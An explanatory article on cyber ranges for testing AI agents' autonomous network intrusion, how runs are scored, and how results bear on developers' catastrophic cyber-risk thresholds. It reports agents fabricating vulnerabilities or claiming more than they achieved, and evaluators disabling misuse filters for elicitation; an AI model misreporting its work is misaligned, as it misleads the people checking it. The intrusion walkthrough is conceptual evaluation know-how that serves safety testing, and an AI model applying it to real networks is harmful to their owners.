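# Cyber ranges for testing network intrusion by AI agents, and what the results mean for catastrophic-risk thresholds

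## What a cyber range is and how an AI agent is tested in one

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which people or programs can stage attacks and score the outcome. *Cyber Ranges*, a short description from the US standards institute NIST, lists training, product development and security testing as the usual purposes. Evaluators of AI systems have a narrower purpose, which is to test whether a language model, given a goal and a set of tools, can carry out an intrusion from start to finish (an end-to-end operation) without a person directing each step.

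Many earlier tests used capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), single security puzzles that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string from a vulnerable system. A model can solve many of them and still be unable to combine the skills into one operation. This difference matters because AI developers have treated a model's failure to complete such an operation on its own as a reason to place it below the most dangerous levels in their safety frameworks.

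### The stages of an intrusion

Security professionals describe an intrusion as an attack chain, an ordered series of stages. Much of the vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. ATT&CK defines each stage by what the attacker is trying to achieve.

Harrow Optics is an invented company with ten machines in three subnets (sections of a network with controlled traffic between them). The first subnet holds a web server and a mail server, which can be reached from the internet. The office subnet, behind a firewall, holds three staff laptops, a file server and the IT administrator's workstation. The third subnet holds a backup server, a database of lens designs, and a directory server, which stores the list of all accounts and controls which accounts can log in to which machines. An AI agent's goal is to steal the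 designs.

The agent begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about the target. It then knows which two machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run, but it doesn't control any machine yet. It gains initial access to the web server through an unpatched flaw. Once it can return to that server and run programs there at will, it has a foothold on one of the ten machines, under an account with few rights.

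The next step is credential theft. On the web server, the agent finds a stored password that the website uses to fetch documents from the file server, which will accept the same password from the agent. The agent also moves from an ordinary account's rights on the web server to an administrator's, a step called privilege escalation. According to the ATT&CK definitions reproduced by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attackers can often enter and explore a network without such rights but need them to achieve their objectives.

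Lateral movement means using one compromised machine or account to reach others. The agent logs in to the file server with the stolen password, finds the administrator's credentials there, and uses them to reach the administrator's workstation and then the directory server. On each new machine it may have to search for credentials and raise its access rights again, so the middle stages repeat several times. Once it controls the directory server, it can open any account in the company. The designs leave Harrow's network only in the last stage, exfiltration, so an agent that stops just before it controls the whole network but hasn't stolen the designs.

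### How evaluators build a range

An evaluator turns Harrow Optics into a range by creating ten virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) described how his team does this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The team runs the virtual machines on powerful physical servers, using a program called a hypervisor. It considered containers, the lighter software packages usually used to build CTFs, but rejected them because they make it hard to run anything other than Linux or to monitor a network realistically. The hypervisor also lets the team control which machines can reach which others and run unpatched software in reasonable safety.

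The evaluator then puts firewalls between the subnets, installs a directory service such as Microsoft's Active Directory, and fills it with employees' accounts and permissions. Next, the evaluator plants weaknesses, such as an unpatched web application, a password left in a file, or an account with more rights than its owner's job requires. Most machines have no part in the attack. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 internal machines, of which 43 are on the attack chain and 113 are decoys. Simulated activity makes the network less static. Ranges of the kind that NIST describes include artificial traffic, web pages and email, and some machines in *AgentCyberRange* restart at intervals, so an agent loses any access that doesn't survive a restart.

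The weaknesses also have to fit together, which is difficult to arrange. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *RangeFactory*, starting from 239 real vulnerabilities, each in its own small test environment. For each one, they recorded what an attacker needs beforehand and has afterwards, and their software looked for combinations that would make a path across three machines. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files cannot lead into one that requires running commands. Even when the recorded conditions of two flaws match, a firewall may block an attack that worked in isolation. Of 23,789 proposed combinations, 1,840 passed the compatibility check. An agent given the recorded attack procedures then tried each of these from end to end and completed 1,148.

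So an agent that had the procedures still failed to solve more than a third of the ranges that looked solvable. If the builders had kept those ranges, a model's failure there might have reflected a broken path rather than a lack of skill. Using a path that someone has already completed rules out that explanation. SpecterOps, the security firm that AISI credits with designing and building its ranges, advertises environments with known completion paths on its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

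Ghanem had a different complaint about ranges that software assembles from parts. In a real company, a document on one machine may reveal the layout of another part of the network, which an attacker can use much later. Such connections are hard to produce unless a person designs the range as a whole.

After each run, the evaluator restores every machine to its original state. Without a reset, the next run could begin with stolen accounts still open and files already moved.

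### The agent loop

The agent works from its own machine, which typically runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. A language model only produces text, so evaluators place it in a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read results and keep notes. The model reads the result of its last action, decides what to try next and writes a command, which the scaffold runs before returning the output. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes this loop as observe, plan, act. The loop repeats hundreds of times in a long test.

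The agent's instructions can be very short. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the agent received the address of the entry point and instructions for logging in to its own attacking machine, but no map of the network or internal passwords. At Harrow Optics, the whole brief might be the web server's address and one sentence about the lens designs.

Every attempt also needs a limit. A token budget caps how much text a model can read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AISI allowed 100 million tokens when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Liu and colleagues instead limited attacks inside a network to 500 steps and two hours. These limits affect the results. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was still making progress as it approached the limit, so a failure in that test shows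 only that the model did not succeed within 100 million tokens.

A run stops when the agent reaches the objective, declares itself finished, or runs out of steps, tokens or time. It can also stop because of a technical fault. Liu and colleagues log the reason each time so that they can distinguish a failed attack from a failed connection to the model. Refusals are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of their runs for safety reasons. They excluded those runs from its success rate, which therefore measures the model's ability only in runs where it did not refuse.

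Evaluators who want to find the upper limit of a model's ability try to remove such obstacles. This is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and also includes improving the scaffold and the instructions. In August 2026, AISI described switching off developers' filters against cyber misuse as common practice in evaluations of advanced models. Scores obtained this way measure the model without the filters that are on when the public uses it.

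### Scoring a run

The evaluator has to verify what the agent achieved before awarding credit, since an agent may claim more than it has done. Liu and colleagues check each machine for markers, in one location for ordinary access and in a protected location for tasks that require administrator rights. Jiang and colleagues hide a separate objective on each vulnerable machine along the path.

Evaluators choose how much credit to give for a partly completed attack. Suppose the evaluator of Harrow Optics divides the attack into 12 steps and marks four of them as milestones: gaining a foothold on the web server (step 3), controlling a machine in the office subnet (step 6), controlling the directory server (step 10) and getting the designs out of the network (step 12). In its first run, the agent takes over the file server and the administrator's workstation, completes step 9, and then uses the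 rest of its tokens trying and failing to reach the directory server. It scores 75% by steps, 50% by milestones and zero by full completion. Four more runs give the following results.

| Run | Steps completed (of 12) | Milestones reached (of 4) | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 11 | 3 | No |
| All runs | 75% | 60% | 1 of 5 |

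An evaluator could truthfully report from this one table that the agent gets through three quarters of the attack on average, that it succeeds 20% of the time, or that it has solved the range. The last claim uses a measure called pass@k, which *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, defines as at least one success within *k* attempts. The agent passes by this measure when allowed five attempts, but it fails if the evaluator requires success in every run.

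The chance of at least one success in five attempts matters for an attacker who can easily retry without being noticed, but the single-run success rate is more relevant if a first failed attempt would alert the victim. AISI reports more than one measure for this kind of test. On The Last Ones, its 32-step simulation of a company network, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

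Scoring only full completion hides near misses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) argues that it cannot separate strong agents from weak ones, citing the example of an agent that does everything except submit the final flag. Four of the benchmarks in that survey give partial credit. Partial credit also works for puzzles. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan and Vízner (2026) set checkpoints within ten CTFs and tested ten models. The best model reached 35% of the checkpoints on average.

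Partial credit can also mislead, because steps differ in size and difficulty. The designer decides how finely to divide the attack into steps, and the hardest one may come near the end. An agent that completes 75% of the steps may need only a small improvement to finish, or it may be facing a kind of problem it has never solved.

### Design choices that set the difficulty

Two ranges of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty, partly because of where the agent starts. An agent outside Harrow's network has to do reconnaissance and gain initial access, while one that starts on a staff laptop skips both stages. At the time of Ghanem's talk, AISI assumed in its ranges that the attacker was already inside, because there are many ways to get in and AISI was more interested in what follows. Success in such a range is therefore evidence only about the later stages of an attack.

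Models do not always start where evaluators planned. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router on Zero Energy, a hardened AISI range, let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over an outer machine. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI intends to test starts from both outside and inside the network in the next version.

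Hints also change the task. Liu and colleagues offer three levels of information for attacks inside a network: the address of the entry machine alone, then a map of the network as well, then details of the weaknesses. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 31.7% with the address alone to 46.3% with more concrete hints, so finding the weaknesses is part of what holds an agent back.

In most ranges, the designers plant an attack path for the agent to find. Zero Energy has no planted path, so the agent has to discover a weakness that the builders did not intend. This is closer to the position of an attacker facing a well-run company, but it makes failure harder to interpret, because nobody can be sure that a way through exists until someone succeeds.

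Ranges also differ in their defences. The Last Ones had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that respond during an intrusion, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. In some of the ranges by Liu and colleagues, another AI agent plays the defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or conspicuous scanning, so the attacker has to balance speed against stealth.

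Finally, testers choose whether to give the agent internet access. An agent with access can read documentation and fetch tools, as a real attacker would, but it can also reach other people's systems. AISI's cyber tests allowed internet access as standard up to the summer of 2026. AISI ran Zero Energy without it.

### Why evaluators moved from puzzles to ranges

AISI began with CTFs for practical reasons. Ghanem said developers often gave it only a short time with a new model before release, so it needed tests that could be run and graded automatically. CTFs suit this because a program only has to compare the agent's answer with the hidden string. Public competitions also provide a human baseline, since hundreds of people may have attempted the same puzzle and the organisers have their times. But competitors publish their solutions, and a model's training data may include them. AISI also used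 its own puzzles, which it had begun to commission before it adapted any public ones, because it believed it knew better than a competition's organisers which risks it wanted to model.

Ghanem's main objection, ahead of leaked solutions, was that CTFs are poor models of the networks that worried his team. Most run on Linux servers, although company networks are full of Windows machines. The usual CTF has a few containers at most, all visible to one another, so a single scan reveals the whole layout, and it contains few false trails. Much of a real intrusion is patient searching that competitors would find dull, but Ghanem suspected that some of the most informative differences between people and models would appear in this work. CTFs also rarely include good defensive monitoring, so they cannot show whether an agent would get caught. Finding a string is also a weak stand-in for a real effect,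 such as moving data out of a network or changing the behaviour of industrial equipment.

A builder could fix each of these faults in a CTF separately. AISI built whole networks instead, partly because the ranges already on the market did not suit it. Some vendors had designed their ranges for the AI systems of the early 2020s. Others had designed theirs to train human staff, and these tended to demonstrate one vulnerability at a time, with little to mislead the player. Ghanem said suitable ranges were scarce because the people able to build a realistic company network are mostly busy defending real ones.

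In his account, ranges also help defenders. The logs record where an agent gets stuck and what traces it leaves, so a defender can learn to recognise an agent by its traces. A human expert can also suggest next steps to the agent, to see how much help it needs to get past an obstacle.

Later measurements support the concern that skill at isolated tasks is a poor predictor of success in a whole operation. In AISI's April 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level CTFs and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with a smaller token budget for the CTFs. The ranges by Jiang and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they track the same agent along the same attack path. Depending on the agent, 24.5% to 47.0% of runs in which it broke into the first machine failed to complete the rest of the attack.

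## What safety frameworks count as dangerous cyber capability

AI developers judge range results against their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond when a model has them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by leading AI developers, compares these thresholds with the alternatives. A limit on the computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. A limit on the probability and severity of harm addresses risk directly but is hard to apply reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between these two. Some developers instead describe an outcome, such as a compromised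 company network, and assess whether a model could bring it about.

The Frontier Model Forum found that safety frameworks typically contain some version of two thresholds for cyber risk. A model meets the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. Agents usually work alone on a cyber range, so the results are mainly evidence about the second threshold.

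### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. Both refer to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent. OpenAI was still using this definition of Critical in September 2026.

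A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Skilled attackers are scarce, for example, so a criminal group can carry out only as many intrusions as its members have time for. OpenAI names two ways a model could remove such limits. It could automate end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (those with sound configuration, current patches and security controls), or it could automatically find and exploit software flaws that matter in real operations. An agent that used familiar methods to break into thousands of reasonably well-run companies would reach High, because OpenAI's concern at this level is that a larger volume of existing attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

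Critical also has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that, with tools but no human intervention, the model can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker, for which no patch exists) and turn them into exploits (working methods of using a flaw). It must be able to do this at every level of severity and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI regards novel operations as generally the most serious threat because they are scarce and unpredictable. It also warns that a single actor able to exploit all software could cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems.

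Harrow Optics is not a hardened target, because its web server is unpatched and passwords are left in files. An agent that stole its lens designs would not meet the attack condition at either level. If Harrow patched its software and removed the passwords from its files, the same theft would be evidence for High. For Critical, the agent would also have to devise a novel strategy against the better-protected network.

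OpenAI first uses a threat model to trace how a capability could lead to severe harm, then tests for that capability. An evaluator therefore does not have to show that the AI model could kill thousands of people. This makes the threshold measurable, but the conclusion that a model is dangerous depends on the threat model as well as the test.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High differently. Under that description, a model is High if it can write zero-day exploits that work from a distance on systems with strong defences, or if it gives an attacker real help with a sophisticated, hard-to-detect intrusion into a company or industrial site. Assistance is easier to achieve than automation, because a model that gets stuck halfway through a range might still help a skilled person past the hardest stages. But the exploit condition is stricter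 in this version, since a flaw can matter in real operations without being a zero-day.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. The upper two of its three cyber tiers largely repeat the wording of High and Critical, but the framework covers much smaller harms: a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

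### What each level requires OpenAI to do

When a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. For cyber capability, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally, and safeguards against the model's own misaligned actions before it uses the model internally at large scale. It must also protect the model against theft during development.

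At Critical, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 does not specify those safeguards, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI also writes. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

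Another clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future work.

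OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, gives more detail on Critical safeguards. During development and before deployment, they must protect against both malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the measures for Astra included stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of its actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges protections by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

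### Long-range Autonomy

A long attack on a range also tests Long-range Autonomy, which OpenAI lists separately from cyber capability. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a threat at the High level, such as a cyberattack. The definition includes social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information) where the attack needs it.

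Long-range Autonomy is a research category, meaning OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for it and has not set a High or Critical level. If a model is High or Critical in another area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. In that report, OpenAI may cite Long-range Autonomy tests to argue that the model cannot cause severe harm autonomously.

OpenAI could thus use a failed range run both as evidence that a model is below a cyber threshold and as evidence that a model above one cannot act alone. These claims are separate, because a model could be Critical because of its exploits and still lose track of its goal during a long intrusion.

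### Google DeepMind's critical level and alert threshold

The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so.

The Frontier Model Forum quoted the cyber level in February, two months before version 3.1. Under that wording, a model would reach the level if it gave enough uplift (the extra ability a person gains from using the model) with high-impact cyber attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". The wording doesn't mention autonomy, zero-days or hardened targets. Because it includes harm, an evaluator would have to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model's help, which is much harder than counting the steps an agent completes.

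Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold that should give notice when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It may also base the alert on expert assessments and other information. A developer using Harrow Optics in this way might set the alert at control of the directory server in one run out of five, long before it expected an agent to defeat a well-defended company.

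When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. A model can therefore reach the alert threshold without having reached the critical level.

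At the critical level, Google DeepMind must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before outside release and support its judgement that it has done so with a safety case. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a safety case review as a detailed analysis of how the company has made the risks manageable. The company does not require these safeguards against misuse for internal use or further development, but it must judge that the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, are secure enough. OpenAI's requirements at Critical are stricter on paper because they include safeguards against misuse and misalignment during development.

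Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for significant risks below the critical level, but set none for cyber. If an assessment finds that a model has reached neither kind of level, Google DeepMind treats the risk from further development and deployment as acceptable. A false negative would therefore have serious consequences. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This matters particularly for cyber risk because somebody has to decide what "severe scale" means.

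### Meta, Anthropic and Amazon

Meta has the threshold closest to what a range tests. The Frontier Model Forum quotes three cyber outcomes from Meta's framework, as they stood on 13 February 2026. Cyber 1 is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. In Cyber 2, a model finds and reliably exploits critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams, which may not involve breaking into a network.

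Anthropic's definition in the same report is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Frontier Model Forum published its report. The quoted definition therefore does not show whether the policy now in force has a formal cyber threshold.

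A model reaches Amazon's threshold when it gives a moderately skilled person material help in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation, even if the model does not carry out an intrusion. Moderate skill means, for example, an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations.

The table compares these thresholds. OpenAI's wording is from April 2025, and the rest is from the Forum's February 2026 report. "Not stated" means the quoted threshold has no such requirement, although the developer may discuss the matter elsewhere.

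| Threshold | Autonomy or help to a person | Hardness of target | Novelty | Scale | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High: attacks | Autonomy | Reasonably hardened | Not stated | Removes limits on scaling | Not stated |
| OpenAI High: exploits | Autonomy | Not stated | Not stated | Removes limits on scaling | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical: exploits | Autonomy | Hardened, real, critical systems | Zero-days | Many systems | Not stated |
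| OpenAI Critical: attacks | Autonomy from a high-level goal | Hardened | Novel strategies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Help | Not stated | Not stated | High-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta Cyber 1 | Autonomy | Best-practice protection | Not stated | One corporate-scale network | Compromise of the network |
| Meta Cyber 2 | Autonomy | Well-secured popular software | Critical zero-days | Not stated | Not stated |
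| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Either | Not stated | Zero-day chains as an example | Extensive intrusions as an example | Destructive attacks |
| Amazon | Help to a moderately skilled person | Not stated | New vulnerabilities | Not stated | Not stated |

### Which clauses a range can test

A range can directly test whether an agent completes an attack from a stated goal without human direction. This ability is the core of OpenAI's attack conditions and of Meta's Cyber 1. Repeated runs show how consistently the agent succeeds, and a range with active defenders can show whether it avoids discovery. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consistent success and avoiding discovery among its examples for the middle tier, and adaptation to hardened defences as an example for the highest tier.

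A cyber range can only partly test whether a model can breach a hardened target, because the builder decides what a hardened network contains. A builder can patch every machine and require multi-factor authentication, but the Frontier Model Forum reports limited consensus on security best practice. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for its High threshold and "hardened" for Critical, without listing the controls that separate them. Two evaluators could therefore build different networks for the same clause and reach different conclusions about the same model.

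Cyber ranges also give only partial evidence of novelty. If the builders planted the attack path, an agent that follows it has found a route they already knew. A range with no planted path, such as AISI's Zero Energy, is a better test, but a route that surprises the builders may still use methods other attackers know. OpenAI's examples of novelty are new zero-days and new methods of controlling compromised machines, so an expert would have to read the logs and compare the agent's methods with known ones.

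An agent's solo run doesn't show how much the model would help a person. To measure that, evaluators could put people on a range, some with the model and some without, and compare how far they get. A solo run also doesn't show how well the model could deceive employees, unless the range's builder simulates them convincingly.

A cyber range is a poor test of the exploit condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold. An agent may find a zero-day during an intrusion, but the condition requires exploits in many critical systems, and a range contains only a small selection of software. Evaluators can test this ability more directly by giving the model widely used, well-protected programs and asking it to find and exploit flaws in them.

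Some clauses depend on facts that a range can't measure. Whether a model would remove a bottleneck for real attackers depends on what limits them now. Meta's Cyber 2 requires a model to find a flaw before defenders patch it, which depends on how fast those defenders work. Google DeepMind's condition depends on who would use the model, how many victims they could reach and how much damage they would do. A range can supply one input to these judgments, the agent's success rate against one kind of network.

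### Why "or" limits what a failed test can show

OpenAI states in *Path to Astra* that a model is Critical if it meets either condition, so a model is below Critical only if it meets neither. Failing on a range is evidence that a model does not meet the attack condition, but it leaves the exploit condition largely untested.

Suppose a model fails a range test, and an evaluator then estimates a 5% chance that it meets the attack condition and a 40% chance that it meets the exploit condition. The chance that the model is Critical is between 40% and 45%, depending on how much the two overlap. If further failures reduced only the 5%, even to zero, the chance would still be 40%. They might also lower the 40% somewhat, because intrusion and exploit development share some skills, but the evaluator would need to test exploit development to know by how much.

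It is possible to have one of these abilities without the other. A security researcher may be excellent at finding flaws in a browser but have no idea how to move through a company's network unnoticed. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and the evidence in its announcement was about finding flaws and developing exploits, which shows that meeting the exploit condition can be enough for that classification.

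Success on a range may not show that an agent has reached a threshold. Meeting one condition is enough, but the agent has to meet every part of it. For the attack condition at Critical, it must complete the whole operation, start from only a high-level goal, use a novel strategy and defeat a hardened target. An agent that completes a weakly defended range has shown that it can complete a whole operation, and perhaps that it can start from only a high-level goal.

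The problem also affects thresholds other than Critical. OpenAI's definition of High lists two conditions after the words "including by", so a model might remove a bottleneck in some third way. Anthropic's earlier wording covered models that enhance attacks as well as those that automate them. A model that does not reach Meta's Cyber 1 could still reach Cyber 2 or Cyber 3.

OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI accepts that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. But it also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Because either condition is enough for Critical, keeping a model below that level under this practice means ruling out both.

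## Why long attack chains are harder than single exploits

An agent that rarely fails at any one step can still fail to complete most attacks. Suppose an attack chain has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, that every step must succeed, and that the result of one step doesn't change the odds of the next. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time then completes the chain in about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it completes about 72%. To finish half the time, it needs nearly 98% at every step.

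This is one possible explanation for a pattern already visible in 2025. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest held that April by Hack The Box, a security training company. AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, performing on par with 403 human teams, but people did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. Each step in those challenges may also have been harder, so the contest can't show that length alone caused the difference.

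### Retries and recovery

Agents can usually retry a failed step. If an agent gets one retry at each step, independent of the first attempt, a 5% chance of failure falls to 0.25% (5% of 5%), and the agent completes the whole chain about 92% of the time instead of 19%. With *r* such retries, the chance of getting past a step is 1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ⁺¹, where *p* is the chance of success on each try.

Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than skill at any step. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its first attempts and has one retry completes 72% of chains, the same share as an agent that succeeds at 99% and never retries. With a second retry, the less skilled agent would complete 97%.

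A retry helps only if the agent notices the failure. Suppose the agent with a 95% success rate misses half of its failures and carries on as though those steps had worked. If it gets one retry for each failure it notices, it completes about 43% of chains, less than half as many as an agent that notices every failure.

In practice, steps are rarely independent, because one cause can produce several failures. If an agent failed 5% of steps on average, but all of these failures fell in the 5% of runs where it misunderstood how the company's accounts work, it would complete 95% of its runs. Retries would not help, because the second attempt would fail for the same reason.

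Jiang and colleagues measured success at each of the three machines along their attack paths. Kimi-K3, the best of their four models, took over the first machine in 73.8% of runs. With the same independent chance at every machine, it would have completed about 40% of the paths, but it completed 55.7%. The other three models also completed more paths than this calculation would predict. This may be because a model that knows one public vulnerability well is likely to know others, but the flaws deeper in the network may also have been easier to exploit.

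Dead ends have the opposite effect. If an agent at Harrow Optics guesses passwords until the administrator's account locks, every later attempt on that account will fail, even if it would otherwise have worked. Alternative routes make the attack easier. If the agent could reach the directory server from either the administrator's workstation or the backup server, and each route independently had a 70% chance of success, at least one would work 91% of the time.

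The calculation shows how sensitive the outcome is to small improvements, but its 19% result is not a forecast for any real agent. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the number of completed attacks, so a modest gain in reliability or error recovery can look like a sudden jump on a range that counts only full completion.

### What goes wrong in long runs

Late in 2025, Irregular, a company that tests the offensive cyber abilities of AI models, argued that models were held back by weak long-horizon autonomy, the ability to pursue one goal through many dependent steps without human direction. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the firm's hardest single tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Yet the same generation of models still struggled in realistic networks. They often wrote correct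 commands and proposed sensible next steps for a particular service, but they had trouble building up a picture of the network and changing approach when one failed. These weaknesses became a greater barrier as the attack chain grew longer.

Long attack chains are harder partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A scaffold for long runs may therefore replace older text with a summary. If the summary of a run at Harrow Optics leaves out the file server's password, the agent has to find it again. A wrong note can do more damage than a missing one. If the agent mistypes the password and records that the server rejected it, it may never try that password again, and every later plan will leave out the machine that holds the administrator's credentials.

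Agents can also fixate on one route, as in the example run at Harrow Optics that stalled at the directory server. Small variations of the same approach use up the budget, but they are not the independent retries assumed above.

Misreading a tool's output can cause similar trouble. An agent that mistakes a timed-out scan for proof that a machine is switched off will drop the machine from its plans. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow an operation that branches, or fix errors they caused.

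Some agents stop before their time runs out. Jiang and colleagues allowed each run 300 turns and one hour. GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest completion rate, 23.5%, and its median run lasted 27.4 minutes, compared with 45 to 49 minutes for the other models. The researchers link its low score to early stopping and less exploration. They counted refusals as failures, so some of these short runs may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

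Invented results are hard to detect because the agent may report them as successes. Irregular cites GTG-1002, a real intrusion campaign in which human operators used a model for much of the work and routinely checked its output. The model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist or misdescribed the target's data. An agent working alone has no operator to check its output, so it must rely on the next step to expose a mistake.

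These failures can be hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that an agent's progress through a range doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for one step or because it couldn't keep planning and working over a long run.

A comparison in the same work suggests that skill at short tasks and skill at long attack chains are partly separate. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind a weaker Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

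### Time horizons for cyber tasks

Evaluators also measure an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time skilled humans need. They find out how long experts need for each task in a set, run the agent on all of them, and fit a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

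METR, a research non-profit, uses this method for software engineering. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes applying it to five sets of cyber tasks in June 2025. The best models then had a horizon of 6 minutes at a 50% success rate, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 5 months.

AISI's series uses its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking web applications. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that human experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. The main results use an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's more familiar 50% and so gives a shorter horizon. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under these conditions,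 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which would multiply the horizon nearly sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI said it could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

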